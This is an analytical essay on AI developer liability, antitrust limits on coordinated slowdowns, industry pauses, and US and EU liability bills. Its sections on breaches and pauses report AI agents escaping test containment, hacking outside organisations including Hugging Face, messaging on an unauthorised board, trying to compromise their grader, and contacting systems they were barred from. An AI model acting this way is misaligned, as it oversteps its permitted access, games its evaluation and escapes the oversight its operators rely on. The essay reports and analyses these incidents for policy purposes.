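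The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objected that Anthropic and other established companies could afford to follow rules that would crush newcomers. It also questioned whether the evaluators were independent, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The cartel objection became harder to dismiss in October, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" to allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a waiver covering only certain conversations.

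Other critics thought the developers did not need a waiver. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow developers to coordinate on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). The antitrust lawyer Miller also saw more room for joint safety work than one might infer from the debate over a waiver (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not currently think a waiver was necessary.

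These critics are probably right about technical information. In 2014, federal agencies said companies could generally share details of computer threats and defences without raising antitrust concerns. Developers could therefore warn one another about a dangerous behaviour they had found in a model. But Mondaq points out that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such agreements may look like a plan to restrict output, and a statute on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

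In the example, sharing technical information would not stop either developer from racing. Each gains $30 billion only if both agree to slow down, and antitrust law offers the least protection for that agreement. Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The case may fail, because endorsing someone else's essay is not obviously an agreement. But it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep their chief executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals at all.

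### Who noticed the breaches

Developers can respond to the threat of liability only if they know what their systems are doing. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their containment environment during the July test, according to Holland & Knight. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Most ran on an unreleased research model.

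The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI published a full account about five weeks after reaching that conclusion, alongside an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This sequence suggests that management could not see the risk. The people in charge do not seem to have known what was happening, so nothing here suggests that OpenAI weighed the danger against a possible lawsuit and chose to accept it.

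Holland & Knight describe the breach as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. It may have been the first to become public, but others had happened earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. An AI system's access to an Australian government portal also went undisclosed for months. The victim of such a breach may not know whom to sue until someone discloses it.

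The incidents partly support Jensen Huang's view that such breaches are engineering problems. Several happened because people had set up tests badly, which a company can fix without a scientific breakthrough. A developer that takes the threat of lawsuits seriously now has good reason to check how it isolates its agents. But Anthropic, which has presented itself as the careful developer since its founding, made similar mistakes. Both companies already had good intentions and feared liability, but this was not enough to prevent the mistakes.

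It is harder to say whether better management could control more capable systems. In his sequel, Amodei argues that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He rejects the idea that it is fixed, and thinks good choices could make it very small. If he is right, the fourth premise could become true as developers improve.

Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. It does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If the group is right, management could run every test competently and still not control the risk. The breaches cannot settle this disagreement, since they involved weaker systems and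 ordinary failures of isolation, but they do show that developers had not yet mastered the easier task of isolating those weaker systems.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

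This is strong evidence against the fifth premise, because the exception fits the race model, in which waiting does little harm to a company with a large lead but may lose any other company the market. Anthropic had a public reputation for caution, directors legally allowed to put safety first, and many employees who joined because they were concerned about AI's dangers. It still decided it could not promise to stop unless it was well ahead.

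Anthropic acted more cautiously than it had promised to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead of several months. Its longest known delay began the same month it withdrew its pledge. The delay fits the new policy, since Anthropic believed it was ahead. It also resembles the behaviour of the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, which stops when it is too far ahead of safety research and waits for the research or its rival to catch up. A lead that lets a company pause is a kind of private incentive, but it protects the public only while the leader is cautious and stays ahead.

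### The pauses and what explains them

OpenAI slowed down several times after the July breach. In August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a week later, so this hold does not seem to have delayed it much relative to its rivals.

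A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot it was not supposed to reach. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would halt other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

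Of these decisions, the shelved release best supports David Sacks's view that the market punishes unpredictable models. OpenAI could expect to lose sales, because a business will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might exceed its instructions. It could also expect lawsuits from any customers the model harmed, and it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell instead. The risk of losing sales probably explains the decision better than the risk of lawsuits, because customers can immediately refuse to buy a model, whereas a lawsuit takes years.

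Liability is a weaker explanation for the August pause. Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over the breach, and Hugging Face later indicated that it would not sue. OpenAI may still have feared a claim from the next victim. But it had also just discovered that it could not contain its agents, its employees and the press were alarmed, and another breach would have invited investigations. Each of these was a reason to pause, so the timing does not show which of them led to the decision. The same is true of the September pause, by which time some members of Congress were also talking about new laws.

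Anthropic also paused some work after its own breaches. At the end of August it said it had halted its external tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and in September he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. His example supports Bessent, because Meta apparently delayed the model without a waiver or an agreement. But Muse, like the release OpenAI shelved, was not ready, and any sensible company would hold back an unready product.

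Anthropic's delay in November is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. News reports of the essay, including Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with the delay.

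The blog Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. It also released new versions of its commercial models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The threat of shareholder lawsuits therefore helps a little by making Anthropic's account more believable, but it does not make the company wait longer.

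Private incentives explain part of this delay. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and any owner would pay to protect them from a thief who could use them to compete with the company or misuse the model. Alignment also has commercial value, since customers want models that follow instructions. Fear of regulation explains less, because Amodei asked Congress for binding rules in the same essay. However, a company that wants to influence a law has reason to look responsible.

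Staff are a more plausible influence than any of the lawsuits. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he encourages them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects some candidates say what Anthropic wants to hear, but thinks the effect is usually good. Researchers have influence because they are scarce and can leave within weeks. But the same power can work against caution, as it did when OpenAI's employees forced Sam Altman's return.

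The delay is also a first, imperfect test of what shareholders want. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew of a delay, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of caution. It does suggest they did not regard six weeks as a disaster. Nobody has tested whether they would accept six months, or a delay that kept a profitable product off the market while a rival sold its own.

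Anthropic is also trying a smaller restriction. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety. Independent evaluators could check those decisions and reassure rivals that a pause was real. But thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

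The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or, in the case of Mythos, a few months. Bessent can fairly cite them as proof that developers can slow down alone, but they do not show that a developer would do so for as long as Lifland thinks necessary, or while losing to competitors. Amodei says no one should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days where Anthropic now waits 14. In the two-developer example, such a rule would replace the $60 billion loss from slowing down alone with the $30 billion gain from slowing down together, without the companies having to negotiate an agreement or trust each other to keep it.

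## The laws being proposed and passed

Congress has not passed a law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Some legislators want to make developers easier to sue, some want to protect them from lawsuits, and others would leave tort law alone and add separate safety duties. The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products to cover software.

| Law or bill | What it does to liability | Main sponsors | Stage |
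|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Extends it, for hacking by agents | Senators Hawley (R) and Murphy (D) | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Extends it, even to careful developers | Representative Trahan (D) | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Extends it, by treating AI systems as products | Senators Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Introduced September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits it, for very large harms | Supported by OpenAI | Proposed 2026 |
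| RISE Act | Limits it, when professionals use AI | Senator Lummis (R) | Introduced June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Limited it for certified developers, as first written | State Senator McNerney (D) | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds safety duties beside it | Illinois legislators | Passed 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Adds safety duties beside it | New York legislators | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
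| FRONTIER Act | Adds federal duties and a single national standard | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Introduced July 2026 |

### Bills that would extend liability

The intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually protects a developer whose agent escaped without its knowledge. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to change that. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop the developer or the person running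 the agent.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that the existing statute has a recklessness provision and suggests it could apply to a company that disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that provision covers reckless damage only if the access itself was intentional, so the bill would fill a gap.

Since the July breach, every frontier developer has had reason to know that its agents can hack. A trial under the bill would therefore mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which juries already decide in negligence cases. The bill could make more difference to victims whose losses are purely financial. Victims often can't recover these losses under state negligence law, but they can sue under the federal statute if they lost at least $5,000. That total can include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data.

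The best argument for the bill is that executives can be imprisoned even if their company can't pay for the damage it causes. In the earlier example, the developer with $1 billion had no financial reason to isolate a test that could do $10 billion of damage, but the bill would give its executives a personal reason to do so. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The best argument against the bill is that a person could go to prison for misjudging which safeguards were reasonable when the industry has barely begun to agree on any.

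RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects to the bill on principle, comparing it to making car makers pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of their cars. The comparison works for a criminal who gets ransomware from a model, but not for the July breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

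That is strict liability, so a developer able to pay for the harm would have reason to cancel or postpone the $350 million test in the earlier example. Negligence law would let the developer run that test.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill for state legislatures based on the same principle. The institute argues that frontier AI has the features of an abnormally dangerous activity, including a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove. In its one-page summary of the bill, it adds that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. The first argument is stronger, because plaintiffs can demand a company's documents once a lawsuit is under way, but those documents won't help them prove carelessness if the company was careful.

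The main objection to Trahan's approach, made by Ramakrishnan, is that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful capabilities. A developer might also have to pay for harm that was mostly a customer's fault, for instance if a business gave an agent its passwords and careless instructions. Limiting strict liability to agents under the developer's own control, including those in tests, would avoid most of these problems.

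The oldest of the three bills is the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin of Illinois introduced with Hawley in September 2025. It would make AI systems products under federal law, settling by statute a question that *Garcia* answered for only one court. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue developers, and a business that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Plaintiffs could claim that a system was negligently designed, lacked proper warnings, did not perform as expressly promised or was unreasonably dangerous because of a defect.

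The bill would also restrict contracts that limit developers' liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A ban on such terms would leave more of the cost of those mistakes with the company that can fix the model. The Future of Life Institute proposes a similar ban in a second model bill. Under that bill, the developer would remain the legal manufacturer of its AI model unless someone made substantial, unforeseeable changes to it.

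Supporters of the AI LEAD Act argue that it would give consumers a clear way to sue. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* adds that developers would have reason to design safer systems from the start. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog about product liability litigation, complained that Congress would be legislating based on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

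The complaint about the chatbot lawsuits is weak, because legislators often act before courts have settled a question. The bill's treatment of past harms is harder to defend. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm occurred. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this may be unfair to developers. Covering past harms would also do nothing for safety, since a company cannot take more care over a model it released two years ago. Because the bill is about products, it is also a doubtful remedy when an unreleased agent escapes from a test.

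A Republican draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would extend liability in similar ways. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released it on 18 March 2026. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, including for financial loss and damage to reputation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design was possible, but they would not need to if a system's design was "manifestly unreasonable".

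### Bills that would limit it

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois legislators passed a different frontier safety bill, SB 315, in spring 2026.

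The case for such a shield is that a single verdict could destroy a company whose models benefit millions of people, and that developers already have little reason to prevent losses far larger than they could pay for. But publishing a report does not make a test safer, and SB 3444 would have distorted developers' incentives to prevent losses they could pay for. A careless developer would have owed $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. Once an accident had begun, the developer would have had a financial reason to let it grow past the threshold.

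The federal RISE Act, introduced by Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming in June 2025, is narrower. It covers professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work, and would leave them responsible for the advice they give. Developers would be protected from many civil lawsuits if they documented publicly what their systems could do and where the systems failed, unless the developers had been reckless. The protection makes some sense when a doctor can check an answer before acting on it, but it would also remove the developer's reason to fix a disclosed flaw that doctors were unlikely to notice.

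Other proposals offer a safe harbour, which protects only companies that meet a stated standard. California's SB 813 was the best-known example when Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. That version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Legislators amended the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, so the 2025 text does not show whether the final law includes this defence. Even without it, a developer could show a jury its certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

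The effect of a safe harbour on safety depends on the developer's wealth as well as on the standard. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could get a certificate by spending $50 million on safety, and would then owe nothing for an accident. A developer that could pay for all $10 billion of damage would cut its safety spending from $200 million to $50 million, and the chance of an accident would rise from 3% to 6%.

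But without a certificate, the developer with only $1 billion would have spent nothing and expected to pay $100 million in damages. Getting certified would save it money and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. A safe harbour can therefore make the poorest developers safer and the richest ones more dangerous. Victims would get nothing from a certified developer, although they could have collected up to $1 billion from the poorer one if it had not been certified.

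A certifier could fix the problem for rich developers by requiring $200 million of precautions. But the poorer developer would not apply, because it would rather risk $100 million in damages. Certifiers paid by developers may also prefer an easy standard, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose which agency rated their bonds.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, examined the state and federal proposals before SB 813 became law and concluded that they might fail to provide meaningful governance in return for liability protection. Its *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommended studying how to combine liability and safe harbours for AI agents. One sensible combination would let a certificate protect developers from punitive damages, which would give them some certainty, while injured people could still claim compensation.

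### Safety duties and what they do for a plaintiff

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025. From January 2027, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* mentions that the law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The Act leaves tort law in place, but injured people cannot sue simply because a developer violated the Act.

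Plaintiffs may still be able to use the violation in a negligence case, though its effect varies by state. New York courts can treat a violation of a state statute as negligence in itself if the statute sets a specific standard of care. In Illinois, violating a statute meant to protect life or property is evidence of negligence, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it acted reasonably. A plaintiff suing over a breach of SB 315 would therefore probably have slightly more to prove than one suing over a breach of the RAISE Act.

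In both states, a plaintiff can rely on a violation only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Frontier safety laws are aimed at catastrophes, which California's SB 53, a similar law from 2025, defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge could decide that such a law was not meant to prevent a few injuries in one hospital, as in the earlier example. The violation would help plaintiffs most after a disaster, when the developer might be unable to pay.

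The violation must also have caused the injury. Failure to publish a plan is rarely the reason an agent escapes, so a late incident report gives a plaintiff a more promising case. If a developer concealed one breach and its agents broke into a hospital the same way a month later, the patients could argue that a prompt report would have led someone to fix the vulnerability.

The duties may be more useful to plaintiffs as a source of evidence. If a developer promises in its published plan to isolate dangerous tests and then fails to do so, a jury can judge it against that promise. A House bill introduced after the OpenAI breach would go further by requiring companies to preserve model weights and activity records after certain incidents, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

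The best argument for these laws is that officials can act on a plan or report before anyone is hurt, which a court usually cannot do. The best argument against them is that a company can write an excellent plan and still run a bad test. A $1 million penalty is also tiny compared with precautions that cost $200 million, though directors are not allowed to knowingly break the law because the fine is small.

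### The White House's position

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for Congress to turn into law. According to Reason, the administration warned against "open-ended liability" in a part of the framework about harmful content, where it also objected to ambiguous standards for what AI may produce. The warning was therefore narrower than the general advice on AI lawsuits that The Fulcrum presented it as. The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully.

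By autumn, officials were presenting lawsuits as an alternative to safety rules. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Trump rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, argued that legislation would soon be obsolete because it would rest on "a static set of knowledge". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Kupor and other officials believed outside audits and reports to company boards had consequences under securities law that rivalled traditional oversight. However, securities law punishes companies for misleading their investors, so it offers limited help to others harmed by AI, such as a hospital.

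Legal experts were less sure that existing law was strong enough. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil warned existing law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. This is most likely when nobody intended the harm and the victim cannot prove that anyone was careless. Officials who want liability to replace regulation therefore have a strong reason to support a bill like Hawley's or Trahan's.

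In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website during tests in May and August. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form had failed to load (Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another test had ended with a false tip to the police. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that delay "will not be tolerated", but it did not specify the consequences.

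A week later, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents, including limits on what agents can access and ways of shutting them down quickly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The practices are voluntary, but a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer would do. The definition suits that purpose well because it covers incidents during training and testing.

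The administration changed its approach in November. At a White House meeting, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that developers would report serious incidents. The officials thought older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reported this, citing Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official.

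There is a good argument for leniency towards developers that report their own incidents. According to Mondaq, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three had not noticed. Those two could not have sued anyone if Anthropic had kept quiet. American aviation has long let pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation, so that officials learn about dangers before they cause a crash.

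These positions are only partly consistent. The October threat and the November leniency are both ways to get companies to report incidents, and a lenient agency does not stop a victim or a state from suing. But Scott Bessent had told Congress not to give developers "a blank check on liability", and two months later the task force asked agencies to treat them more leniently. Leniency is also worth offering only in exchange for information. If the agencies limited liability even for incidents a company had concealed, they would give up a threat and might learn nothing.

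The March framework conflicts with the autumn position mainly over misuse. Under the March recommendation, a state could not penalise the developer in the ransomware example for the criminal's attack, though it is unclear whether a jury's award of damages would count as a penalty. When an agent escapes from a test, no outside criminal is involved, so the recommendation would not protect the developer. If the White House wanted liability to replace regulation, it would need to say clearly that victims can still sue in both cases.

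### Federal preemption and the midterm elections

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, matters a great deal for AI liability because most tort law is state law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the order did not address product liability. A president also cannot abolish state tort law by executive order.

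Congress could override state liability law, but the leading proposal would preserve most of it. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development but preserve laws of general application, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Negligence law should survive because it applies to everyone. A state statute making only frontier developers strictly liable for their tests might not, because a court could see it as regulating development.

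*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. The sponsors say a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Capitol Releases.

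The best argument for a national standard is that a model trained in one state is used in all of them, so a developer should not have to prepare several versions of the same audit. The federal government also has more expertise and intelligence than any state. The research group LawAI argues that Congress should act because officials have been improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI. But states can correct their mistakes faster than Congress can, and a weak federal standard would prevent them from setting a stronger one. Hendrix notes that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that scrutinised the preemption clause.

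A federal safety law can also block lawsuits by accident. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not bring state claims over the design of a medical device that the FDA had approved after a full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs. David Sacks was therefore right to worry about an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Congress can avoid that result by stating in the law that approval does not protect a developer from lawsuits, as Weil and Dario Amodei both want.

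Any of these federal bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced in the Congress elected in the November midterms. Durbin and Lummis did not seek re-election, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act would each need a new lead sponsor. Hawley and Murphy's bill does not have that problem. RedState, which opposes their bill, described it as unlikely to pass in 2026 but did not rule out its passage in the next Congress.

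Party control matters less than usual because both parties are divided. Hawley wants to make developers liable, while fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China at the same hearing. Trahan negotiated the preemption clause, but fellow Democrat Ted Lieu and his co-chairs on a House commission said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. A Democratic majority in either chamber would make a hearing on Trahan's liability draft more likely, but Trump could still veto it, and neither party is close to the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto.

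In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So far, bills about children have advanced further than bills about AI agents. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for some harmful chatbots (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

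### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive that courts had trouble applying to software. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but probably not a company that publishes model weights to promote its paid services.

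A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to learn after release. A developer remains responsible for defects that arise later if it still controls the product, for example through updates. These rules suit AI models better than the old rule, which focused on when a product left the factory.

Suppose a patient in France is badly hurt because a medical assistant recommended a dangerous dose. To win, she must show that the software was defective, that she suffered a loss the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in several ways:

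- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
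- If the software was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions, or argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may disallow that defence. It might also argue that bad advice is information, not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not strictly liable for a harmful health tip, because the advice was not part of the physical newspaper. This argument would be weaker if the patient could point to a flaw in how the developer's software worked, much as Megan Garcia did in Florida.

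Under the second presumption, if lawmakers set a binding safety requirement for AI products and a company breaks it, the breach clearly and directly helps the injured person in court. This gives companies another reason to comply with the requirement. American states differ on how such a breach affects a plaintiff's case.

The directive allows only individuals to claim, and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes. It excludes property used solely for work, purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The hospital in the earlier example could not use it to recover the cost of its deleted records, though its injured patients might have a claim. No one could use it to claim for harm caused by an agent that escaped from a test, because the developer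 had not placed that agent on the market.

The strongest argument for the directive is that the company best able to explain an AI system loses if it refuses to do so. The directive also bars developers from using contracts to avoid liability to injured people. The strongest argument against it is that a court may presume a defect largely because a product is complicated, and advanced AI is always complicated. A small European company that built its product on another developer's model could be liable for a flaw it cannot inspect, though it could seek a contribution from that developer.

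The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with other losses. It would have made negligence easier to prove under national law, including in claims by businesses and claims against companies that used an AI system badly. In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between Parliament and the member countries. Several governments and industry groups thought the EU's AI Act and the new product rules already covered enough, and the Commission was trying to reduce the burden of digital regulation to help European companies compete.

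Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to technology companies. The announcement coincided with a speech in Paris in which the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation, though the Commission denied that American pressure had influenced it. For people injured by AI products, the withdrawn directive did overlap with the new product rules, and it would have added complexity. But the product rules do not help a European hospital whose records an escaped agent has deleted. The hospital would have to sue under its own country's negligence law, without the disclosure order and the presumption of fault that the directive would have provided for high-risk systems.
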